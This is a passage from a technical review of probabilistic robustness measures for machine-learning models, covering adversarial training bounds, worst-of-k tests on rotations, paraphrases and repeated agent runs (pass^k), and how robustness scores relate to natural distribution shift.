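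The noise gaps cannot use the same denominator as the noise scores. If they did, the gap for PGD training could be at most 0.37 points, because its test score is 99.63%. The gaps apparently also count misclassified images, so they include ordinary overfitting.

A small gap can also mean that a network does badly on both training and test images. Noise training has almost no gap under PGD because the attack succeeds on both.

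Zhang and colleagues use algorithmic stability to explain why methods that sample random perturbations have smaller gaps. If two training runs whose data differ in a single example produce nearly the same network, no example has much influence, and performance on the training data should carry over to new data. They therefore examine how much the weights of the two runs can differ.

For ordinary training with a smooth loss, similar weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ lead to similar updates on the same example:

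$$\|\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_2)-\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_1)\|\le\beta\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|$$

Random perturbations do not change this, because they are drawn without regard to the weights. In adversarial training, a tiny change in the weights can make a completely different perturbation the most damaging one. The update then jumps, and the right-hand side needs an extra constant $J$, which grows with the size of the perturbation set. After $T$ training steps on $n$ examples, the researchers' bound is

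$$\text{gap}\le\frac{1}{n}+\frac{2L^2+nLJ}{\beta(n-1)}\,T$$

where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. If $J$ is zero, the bound shrinks towards zero as examples are added. If $J$ is positive, it never falls below $LJT/\beta$, however much data there is.

This argument works for noise training, but the proof for CVaR training is incomplete. CVaR training excludes every perturbation whose loss is below the threshold $\alpha$, so a tiny change in the weights can switch a perturbation's gradient on or off. This is the kind of jump that $J$ describes. The paper's proof bounds the jump but doesn't show that it shrinks as the weights get closer together, so it doesn't establish smoothness. Averaging over many perturbations might smooth out the jumps, but the proof doesn't show this either.

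The experiments also contradict the paper's claim that sampling methods consistently have smaller gaps. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the noise gap is 24.84 points for noise training but 20.11 for CLP, 17.93 for MART and 3.65 for ALP. ALP's small gap is not very impressive, because its clean accuracy is only 43.68%.

Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to explain the differences between adversarial methods. A penalty that keeps the outputs on original and attacked images close together can reduce $J$, and the four methods with such a penalty do have smaller gaps under attack than PGD training on CIFAR-10. But KL-PGD has no such penalty, and its gap of 14.57 points is smaller than those of TRADES, MART and CLP, so the attack used in training evidently matters too.

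### Training time and the need for separate methods

On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data with a ResNet-18 takes three seconds for both standard and noise training, 22 to 36 seconds for the six adversarial methods, 61 seconds for CVaR training and 160 seconds for AT-PR. CVaR training takes twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues presented it as requiring considerably less computation. For ViT-Large, a pass takes 82 seconds with noise training and 950 seconds with PGD training.

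The faster adversarial variant in PRBench filters the training data. In one setting, filtering cut the time per pass for TRADES from 25 to 16 seconds, with almost no change in clean or quantile accuracy. It also reduced the noise gap from 9.62 to 4.57 points, slightly below the gap for noise training.

Based on these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that there may be little practical need for separate methods to train probabilistic robustness. They call the hypothesis bold and invite others to test it, and they say they don't consider such methods obsolete. Five of the group had also worked on AT-PR, whose paper presented the lack of a dedicated method as a gap to fill (Zhang and colleagues). Three of the group proposed another dedicated method, PAT, in 2026.

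For AT-PR, the evidence supports the hypothesis. The method helps only if the widest failing region around an image differs from the one with the highest loss, and PRBench reports that they are the same for about 90% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, AT-PR's quantile accuracy is only 0.23 points higher than PGD training's, and it takes five times as long to train. KL-PGD has higher clean accuracy and slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack than AT-PR, and trains in a sixth of the time.

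The hypothesis does not hold for noise training, which is also aimed at probabilistic robustness. When the noise is about as strong as expected and there are no attacks, noise training gives correct and robust answers more often than adversarial training on six of the seven datasets, with about a tenth of the compute. Adversarial training is worth the extra compute if attacks are possible or if the noise may be much stronger than expected.

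## Testing with the worst of k random transformations

One of the simplest tests intermediate in severity between random noise and a full attack draws $k$ random perturbations of each input and counts a failure if any of them makes the model answer incorrectly. The tester needs only the model's answers, not its gradients or a separate estimate of each input's failure probability. Researchers first applied this worst-of-$k$ test to rotated and shifted photographs. Many tests of language models now do the same with paraphrases or repeated runs.

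### What the test measures

An input with failure probability $p$ passes $k$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^k$, so it fails the test with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Failure probability of the input | Fails worst-of-10 | Fails worst-of-100 | Fails worst-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

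An input whose failure probability per draw is $1/k$ fails the test roughly 63% of the time. The cutoff is gradual, unlike the hard threshold in quantile accuracy. With 100 draws, an input with a 0.1% failure probability per draw still fails about one test in ten, and an input with a 3% failure probability passes about one in twenty.

Averaging $(1-p)^k$ over all inputs gives the worst-of-$k$ accuracy, which is also a weighted average of quantile accuracies:

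$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p(x))^k\big]=\int_0^1 k(1-\rho)^{k-1}\,\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)\,d\rho$$

The weights add up to one and, when $k>1$, are larger for smaller tolerances. The weighted average tolerance is $1/(k+1)$, so a worst-of-$k$ test roughly corresponds to a tolerance of $1/k$. At $k=1$, all tolerances have equal weight, and the result is accuracy under random noise.

The same weights apply to the loss. The expected maximum of $k$ draws is a weighted average of the loss quantiles $Q_\rho$:

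$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k}\,\ell(\delta_i)\Big]=\int_0^1 k(1-\rho)^{k-1}\,Q_\rho\,d\rho$$

In the earlier example with four loss values, the highest loss in ten draws is 0.1 with probability 35%, 1 with 56%, 3 with 8.6% and 10 with 1.0%. The expected highest loss is 0.95, compared with a mean loss of 0.217 and a maximum of 10. The expected highest loss rises to 2.93 for 100 draws and 7.43 for 1,000.

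A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of loss quantiles in which the weights never decrease towards the higher losses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes these measures as coherent, so they avoid a single quantile's defect of understating the combined risk of two components. The tail average is a spectral risk measure. It is closely related to the expected worst of $k$, which never exceeds the tail average at $\rho=1/k$. In the example, the average of the worst 10% is 1.27 and the average of the worst 1% is 3.7.

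If a random transformation causes an error with probability $p$, the tail average of the errors at $\rho=1/k$ is $\min(kp,1)$. The chance of failing a worst-of-$k$ test is always between 63% and 100% of this value, so the test approximates the tail average and takes little computation. Testing 10,000 images with $k$ draws each gives an unbiased estimate of worst-of-$k$ accuracy, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The score depends on $k$, so two testers can compare results only if they use the same number of draws.

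### Two models with the same average

The two models compared earlier are both 99% accurate under random noise but get very different scores on this test. Model A fails on 1% of the perturbations of every input, while model B always fails on the same 1% of inputs.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under perturbation | 99% | 99% |
| Worst-of-10 accuracy | 90.4% | 99% |
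| Worst-of-100 accuracy | 36.6% | 99% |
| ProbAcc(0.05) | 100% | 99% |
| ProbAcc(0.005) | 0% | 99% |

At a tolerance of 5%, model A ranks first by quantile accuracy, but model B ranks first on every worst-of-$k$ test with more than one draw. The rankings still differ when $k$ is set to 20 to match the tolerance, and model A scores 81.8% on that test.

The measures disagree because they treat thinly spread failures differently. Quantile accuracy ignores these failures as long as every input's failure probability stays within the tolerance. In contrast, the score that averages $(1-p)^k$ over inputs is lowest, for a given average failure probability, when all inputs are equally likely to fail. Saying only that a model did well on "an intermediate measure" therefore doesn't show whether the tester prefers failures to be spread across many inputs or concentrated in a few.

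Which model is better depends on how people use it. Model B is better for long runs of similar inputs, like the camera's in the earlier example. Model A is better if the system can combine several answers, because a majority vote over three independent perturbations reduces its error rate from 1% to 0.03% but leaves model B's unchanged.

### Rotated and shifted photographs

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) introduced the worst-of-$k$ attack in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, a study of two ordinary transformations, rotations and shifts. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. Each perturbation has only three parameters: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift.

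With so few parameters, the researchers could try a grid covering the whole perturbation set, with 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per image. They compared this grid search with a single random transformation, the worst of ten random transformations, and a 200-step gradient search over the three parameters. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The researchers did not report the two middle tests for the networks with worst-of-10 training.

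| Dataset and training | Clean | One random | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 20.13 | 62.69 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (pixel changes) | 80.21 | 58.33 | 19.38 | 33.24 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10, random transformations | 90.02 | 90.92 | 79.92 | 85.92 | 58.90 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34 | 92.35 | – | – | 69.17 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 47.83 | 63.12 | 31.42 |
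| ImageNet, random transformations | 65.96 | 68.60 | 50.62 | 66.05 | 32.90 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14 | 73.19 | – | – | 52.76 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, ten random transformations caused most of the accuracy loss that the full grid did. The results also show that failures are unevenly distributed across images. If every image had the same failure probability, an average accuracy of 60.93% would lead to a worst-of-10 accuracy of 0.7%, but the measured value was 20.13%. The gap is larger on ImageNet, where the same calculation gives 1% and the measured value was 47.83%. Many ImageNet photographs therefore withstand nearly every rotation and shift, while others fail often.

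Networks still fail when the transformations cut nothing off the image. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it left the frame, and trained networks on these images. Grid search still reduced the accuracy of the standard networks to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. Adversarial training against pixel changes gave little or no protection. An MNIST network trained this way had 1.20% accuracy under grid search, compared with 26.02% for a standard one.

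Gradient search, the standard method for finding harmful pixel changes, did about as badly as a single random draw on both standard networks. The researchers plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low. On MNIST they also found wide flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops, so it often ends on a low one. This matters little in pixel space, because the peaks Mądry and colleagues found there were of similar height.

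Later work supports this explanation. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found grid search the strongest attack on rotations and shifts, and a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) simulated the roll of an aircraft's camera in turbulence, a perturbation with one parameter. A gradient attack again did no better than random search, but an optimiser that divides up the whole range of angles found worse cases at every limit from 2 to 30 degrees.

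### Training on the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues also trained networks by drawing ten random transformations of each image, computing the loss on each, and updating the network on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training, since nine of the ten draws need only a forward pass.

Compared with training on one random transformation per image, the method raised grid accuracy from 58.90% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.90% to 52.76% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy also rose, by ten points on ImageNet, which brought it back to the level of standard training. But the experiment did not include a network trained on the average of ten draws, so some of the gain may come from seeing more transformations.

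*MaxUp* (2020), which applies the same idea to general data augmentation, gives a reason why the maximum should help beyond that. For a small perturbation, the loss changes roughly in proportion to its gradient. Harmful and harmless changes cancel in an average over symmetric noise, but not in a maximum. With Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ and ten draws,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le 10}\,\ell(\delta_i)\Big]\approx \ell(0)+1.54\,\sigma\,\|\nabla\ell\|$$

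so training on the worst draw also penalises steep losses. It is cheaper than averaging over the same ten draws, which would require ten gradients.

The researchers then added voting at test time, in which the network classifies several random rotations and shifts of the image it receives and returns the most common answer. Voting raised the best grid accuracy to 81.52% on CIFAR-10 and 56.45% on ImageNet. As with model A, it helps because the network misclassifies many images under only a small share of transformations. But on the standard CIFAR-10 network, which fails on 39% of random transformations, voting lowered clean accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%.

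### Pixel noise in thousands of dimensions

The worst of ten draws is a strong test for rotations but a weak one for pixel noise, for the same reason that CVaR training on random draws gave no protection against PGD. If a flat decision boundary depends equally on all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the most harmful of ten uniform draws moves the image towards the boundary, on average, only 1.6% as far as the worst allowed change does. This rises to 2.6% for 100 draws and 3.4% for 1,000.

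Progress is this slow because the maximum of $k$ normal variables grows only as $\sqrt{\log k}$. Covering half the distance would take more than $10^{500}$ draws.

Random draws are much less likely to miss failures when a transformation has only three parameters. If a failure requires the angle and both shifts to fall within a particular tenth of their ranges, one draw in a thousand still finds it. Rice and colleagues' results for rotations and crops are consistent with this explanation. A high worst-of-$k$ accuracy is therefore informative when the transformations have few parameters, or when the attacker has only $k$ random tries. For pixel noise, it provides almost no evidence of robustness to an attacker who can compute gradients.

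### The worst of several paraphrases

People can ask a language model the same question in many ways, though a few parameters like an angle and two shifts can't describe all the variations. A tester can collect several wordings of each question and record the worst result. The score depends on whether the tester takes the worst case before or after averaging over questions. Choosing the worst format for a whole benchmark gives a lower score than the average format, and choosing the worst wording separately for each question gives a score that is no higher than that and usually much lower.

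*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an early result in which accuracy differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested paraphrases instead. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark, and people checked and corrected them. A judge model then estimated the probability that each answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.18% on average across the original requests and their paraphrases, but 9.38% when only the worst of the eleven wordings of each request was counted. The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another, even within the Llama family.

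In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer open models with 7 to 34 billion weights. A language model rewrote each problem in several ways, for example more politely, as a program or as a series of smaller questions. Another model discarded rewrites that changed the answer, leaving about 20 per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 answered 93.4% of the original problems correctly, but it answered every wording correctly for only 38.2% of problems.

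Phi-4 could score 38.2% even if it failed on only 4.7% of rewordings, given 20 wordings per problem and the same failure probability for every problem. Actual failure rates vary widely with the type of rewrite. Across all models and benchmarks, splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding blank space did so for 11.7%.

The worst-case score also depends on how many wordings are tested. Testing one rewrite per problem revealed 30% of the problems whose result changed under the full set, testing five revealed 74%, and testing ten revealed 93%. These percentages are relative to the changes found with the full set, and further rewrites would probably have revealed more. The full set ranged from 3 to 92 wordings per problem and was larger for multiple-choice questions, so the worst-case scores for different benchmarks are not directly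 comparable.

Mistakes in the test add up across rewrites in the same way as the model's mistakes. If 2% of rewrites accidentally changed the correct answer, a perfect model would fail about a third of problems when each had 20 wordings. Thakur and colleagues have not checked their rewrites or their judge against human judgments. When they used other language models to rewrite and judge, the average drop from the original score to the worst case fell from 45.9 points to between 34.0 and 36.2. The drop remained large, but about a quarter of it depended on which models did the rewriting and judging.

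*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested larger commercial models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful of three paraphrase styles, applied to a whole benchmark, lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5. Typing errors and similar changes to words lowered accuracy by up to 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better with its usual settings.

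They also split the variance of the results into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from changing the prompt. For some models, the prompt accounted for up to half of the total. If $p$ is a question's failure probability over the prompt variants, the prompt part is

$$V_{\text{prompt}}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

This equals the difference between accuracy on one random variant and accuracy on the worst of two. If a model is 80% accurate and half of its variance comes from the prompt, it would therefore score 72% on the worst of two variants. In the earlier example, the prompt accounts for all of model A's variance and none of model B's. The average drop cannot distinguish the two models, because improvements on some questions can cancel losses on others.

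Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be ordinary variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their figure as an upper bound. To remove this variation, Thakur and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, still found differences between repeated runs at that setting. They attribute these differences to causes such as rounding errors and changing server load.

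### Repeated runs of an agent

Agents are language models that carry out tasks by using tools, and their results often differ between runs even if nobody changes the request. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for this case, the probability that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With $p$ as the chance that a run fails, this is the average of $(1-p)^k$, so pass^k is worst-of-$k$ accuracy with random runs in place of random perturbations. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a task succeed, an unbiased estimate is

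$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. A task with four successes in five runs contributes 0.4 to pass^3. The similarly named pass@k measures the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds.

In τ-bench, the agent serves a customer played by another language model, and a run succeeds only if it leaves the database in the correct state and gives the customer the required information. On retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if each task had always succeeded or always failed.

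In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran more recent models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The table gives the results in per cent. The third column is the share of tasks that a model completed in all 20 runs, calculated here from the published counts.

| Model | Average of single runs | All 20 runs succeed | At least one of 20 succeeds |
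|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 25.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 45.6 | 71.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 13.4 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 7.5 | 89.4 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are a real instance of the two-model example. Their averages differ by one point, but Astra always succeeded on 231 tasks and always failed on 147, while Kimi-K3 always succeeded on 68 and always failed on 31. An operator who leaves an agent unattended on a recurring task has reason to prefer Astra. Kimi-K3 is the better choice if the operator can check each result and safely retry after a failure.

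Li and colleagues report slightly higher values of pass^20 for most models, including 46.89% for Astra and 17.60% for Kimi-K3, because they use $(c/n)^k$ instead of the unbiased formula. The unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, while theirs gives 36% for a task with 19. Their formula distinguishes better between weak models but overstates the reliability of inconsistent ones.

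The simulated customer opens every run with the same request but words later replies differently, so the test covers some variation in wording as well as repetition. System errors also count as failures. If they affected 1% of runs, they alone would reduce a perfect agent's pass^20 to 82%.

Other results also show a drop at much smaller $k$. On *E-Bench* (2026), Kimi-K3 averaged 73.79% and had a pass^3 of 58.82%. Papers often compare pass^3 with pass@3 instead, which makes the gap look larger because it compares the worst of three tries with the best of three. For Kimi-K3 on E-Bench, the gap grows from 15 to 29 points. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, pass@3 was two to three times as high as pass^3. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1% for Claude Opus 5 in one configuration, so an agent that nearly always succeeds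 within three tries can still be unreliable on a single one.

Small benchmarks make such figures uncertain. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to work out a circuit from experiments on its pins. In the basic setting, GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 27.8% of the 18 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 33.3%, a difference of one task.

### Consistency and ability

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is inconsistent or that it is bad at the tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026) therefore divides pass^k by the average success rate. At $k=20$, using the counts of tasks at which each agent always succeeded, this ratio is 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.71 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.23 for Kimi-K3. The ratio only partly separates the two causes. If all tasks are equally hard and the success rate is $a$, it equals $a^{k-1}$, so it still rises with ability.

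Rabanser and colleagues instead score consistency on each task as $(2p-1)^2$, which is one if all runs succeed or all fail, and zero if half of them fail. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Consistency generally remained low and improved much less than accuracy, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

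The same study tested five paraphrases of every task, but it divided the average accuracy on the paraphrases by the original accuracy. This is an average-case measure, so it could not distinguish model A from model B. Pass^k can also hide changes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that the total does not show which tasks became more or less reliable, and compares repeated runs task by task instead.

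If every request is different and arrives once, the expected number of failures depends only on the average success rate, so GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would fail about equally often. Consistency is valuable when requests recur, because an operator can find the tasks that an agent reliably completes and delegate only those. Twenty successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable on a task, since they show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 14%.

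## Predicting accuracy under natural distribution shift

In most robustness tests, the tester chooses the perturbations, such as pixel noise, rotations or paraphrases. Once a model is in use, its inputs also change in ways nobody designed, as when a hospital replaces its scanners or biologists set up a wildlife camera in a new forest. An intermediate measure would be especially useful if models that rank higher on it were also more accurate under such natural distribution shifts. A brief search found no study that compares models' probabilistic robustness rankings with their accuracy under natural shift. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns average-case and worst-case tests.

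### Effective robustness

Researchers usually study accuracy under natural distribution shift by testing many models on an ordinary test set and a shifted one, then plotting one accuracy against the other. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Their natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that reproduces the original test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

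For the 78 models trained without any robustness method, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding), and nearly as well on ObjectNet (0.95). A robustness measure is therefore only informative if it predicts something that clean accuracy does not. Taori and colleagues call this remainder effective robustness:

$$\mathrm{ER}(h)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(h)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(h)\big)$$

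Here $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same clean accuracy. To find it, the researchers convert each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ and fit a straight line to the standard models' converted clean and shifted accuracies.

A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering the network's accuracy on both test sets. The researchers therefore also report relative robustness, which is the network's accuracy on the shifted test set with the method minus its accuracy on that set without it. A useful method improves both effective and relative robustness.

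Testing quantile accuracy in this way would require the same correction for clean accuracy. If misclassified images count as failures, $\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)$ depends heavily on clean accuracy, so it would correlate with shifted accuracy even if it contained no other information. The baseline relationship between clean and shifted accuracy also needs checking for each dataset, because *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that it can be negative.

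### Corruptions, attacks and new photographs

The table shows five of the ResNet-50 networks that Taori and colleagues tested. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent, and the last is in percentage points. The PGD column is an average over four fairly weak attacks. DeepAugment distorts training images with an altered image-to-image network, and AugMix blends several random changes.

| Training | Clean | Corruptions | PGD | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
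|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 42.1 | 21.5 | −0.36 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial | 62.4 | 32.4 | 60 | 0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 29.7 | 0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | 33.7 | −0.08 |

Accuracy under corruptions ranges over 26 points and accuracy under PGD over almost 40, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varies by only about one point. Some of that variation may itself be chance, since another standard ResNet-50 in the collection scored −0.77. With so little variation, no measure based on altered pixels could have predicted much here.

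Training on more data was the main exception, though it did not always help. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, but one trained on 300 million images had one of −0.23 points.

Results differed on ImageNet-R, a set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A larger network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did 11.2 points better than its clean accuracy predicted. One adversarially trained network did 22.7 points better than predicted and improved on its baseline by 5.7 points. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, effective robustness to corruptions correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-R (0.76). Whether a synthetic test predicts natural robustness therefore depends strongly on the shift.

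### The worst frame of a video

The small natural changes between nearby video frames suit a worst-of-$k$ test. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) took one anchor frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. Four people checked every pair of frames and removed neighbours that differed visibly from the anchor because of motion, blur or a new background. The median anchor kept 20 neighbours.

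A network fails on a video if it misclassifies any of the similar frames. If $F_i$ is the set of similar frames in video $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct class, the score over $N$ videos is

$$\text{worst-frame accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{v\in F_i}\,\mathbf{1}\big[h(v)=y_i\big]$$

The test resembles the worst-of-$k$ tests of rotations, but the frames are consecutive moments of one scene and not independent draws.

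The videos came from two sources, and the table gives percentage accuracy on each. The networks are ResNet-50s unless labelled otherwise.

| Training | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | Worst frame | YTBB-Robust, anchor | Worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 67.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| With JPEG-compressed images | 68.8 | 53.2 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
| Adversarial (ResNeXt-101) | 54.3 | 40.8 | 53.6 | 43.2 |
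| Fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuned on video frames (ResNet-152) | 84.8 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 84.7 |

The median drop over all networks on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 16 points. For YTBB-Robust, the paper gives a median of 10, but most of the networks in its full list lost 13 to 17 points. The standard ResNet-50 was right on the anchor and wrong on a nearly identical neighbour in at least 15% of the ImageNet-Vid-Robust videos. Its failures were concentrated in some videos. If it had misclassified each frame independently with the same probability, its worst-frame accuracy would have been 0.04% instead of 52.5%.

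Gu and colleagues, whose work Shankar and colleagues discuss, ran an average-case test on similar videos and found a much smaller drop in accuracy. They compared frames at a fixed distance from each other, and the best classifiers lost about 3% at distances of up to 0.3 seconds. Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their own stricter measure. The average would badly mislead someone who needs a correct answer on every frame, but it might not mislead someone whose system can combine answers over several frames.

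Fine-tuning on video raised accuracy most and reduced the drop on YTBB-Robust from 13.2 to 9.4 points, but left the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust at about 15 points. Training on synthetic noise, blur or compression did not substantially reduce the drop on either set. The adversarially trained network had smaller drops than the standard one, but was less accurate on both anchors and worst frames. Taori and colleagues found the same trade-off across more networks. On average, adversarially trained models were 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate on the worst frames of the two sets than their anchor accuracy predicted. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

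### Which synthetic tests match which shifts

Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlation between effective robustness in each synthetic test and effective robustness under each natural shift. The next table covers only models with a robustness method or extra training data. Where a cell has two values, the first is for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and the second for YTBB-Robust.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Anchor frames | Worst frames |
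|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.52 |
| Average over PGD attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.84, 0.70 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40, 0.34 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56, 0.39 | 0.22, 0.15 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04, −0.03 | −0.64, −0.60 |

Robustness to attacks best predicts robustness on worst frames, while the corruption average is a better predictor of accuracy on single frames. But the kind of change seems to matter at least as much as whether the test takes an average or a maximum. Accuracy under JPEG compression, an average-case measure, predicts worst-frame robustness almost as well as accuracy under PGD does, and higher accuracy in fog goes with lower worst-frame robustness.

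Adversarially trained networks probably explain much of this pattern. They resist PGD and pixel noise, do badly in fog, and do better on worst frames than their low accuracy would suggest. Taori and colleagues note that the link between robustness to attacks and robustness on video comes from these networks, so the high correlations do not mean that PGD accuracy would rank ordinary networks correctly.

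Although the measures at both extremes correlate only weakly with robustness to natural shift, an intermediate measure could still predict it better. Rice and colleagues' experiment with different values of $q$ showed that rankings can change between the extremes. For pixel noise, however, an intermediate measure is unlikely to predict much better. In thousands of dimensions, quantile accuracy at practical tolerances behaves almost like an average, and average accuracy under Gaussian noise had practically no correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

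Transformations with only a few parameters are better candidates. Taori and colleagues' collection includes ResNet-18 networks whose names indicate training on either one random rotation or the worst of ten, each at two settings. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 0.72 and −0.05 points for the worst-of-ten networks and 0.19 and 0.73 points for the random-rotation networks. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each score is about half a point, so neither kind of training has a clear advantage. This comparison tests an intermediate training method, not how well an intermediate measure ranks models.

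A corruption that predicts natural robustness well may also be a poor one to train on. Robustness to brightness changes had the highest correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes scored −0.28 there, about the same as the standard network. Choosing the corruptions well can help rank existing models. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) grouped corruptions by how far robustness to one carries over to another, and used the groups to build test sets that predict natural robustness better than existing ones.

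### Newer models and larger training sets

Most models in the 2020 collection were trained on the standard ImageNet training set, but many current vision models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual corruption test therefore no longer measures how such models handle unfamiliar images. They tested 58 vision models on 16 broad classes and found that scores on the usual corruptions had levelled off near the maximum. Scores differed widely on six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as mosaics made of other pictures.

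This objection also applies to intermediate measures. If a model was trained on the same blur and noise that make up the perturbation distribution, its quantile accuracy or tail average may reflect that training rather than robustness to new conditions. The distortions in LAION-C avoid this overlap, but they are synthetic, so a high score on them is not evidence of robustness to natural shift either.

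Accuracy gains on controlled shifts can also shrink on real data. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world datasets. The study also found that large pretrained models did well on the controlled datasets but were often of limited use on the real-world ones.

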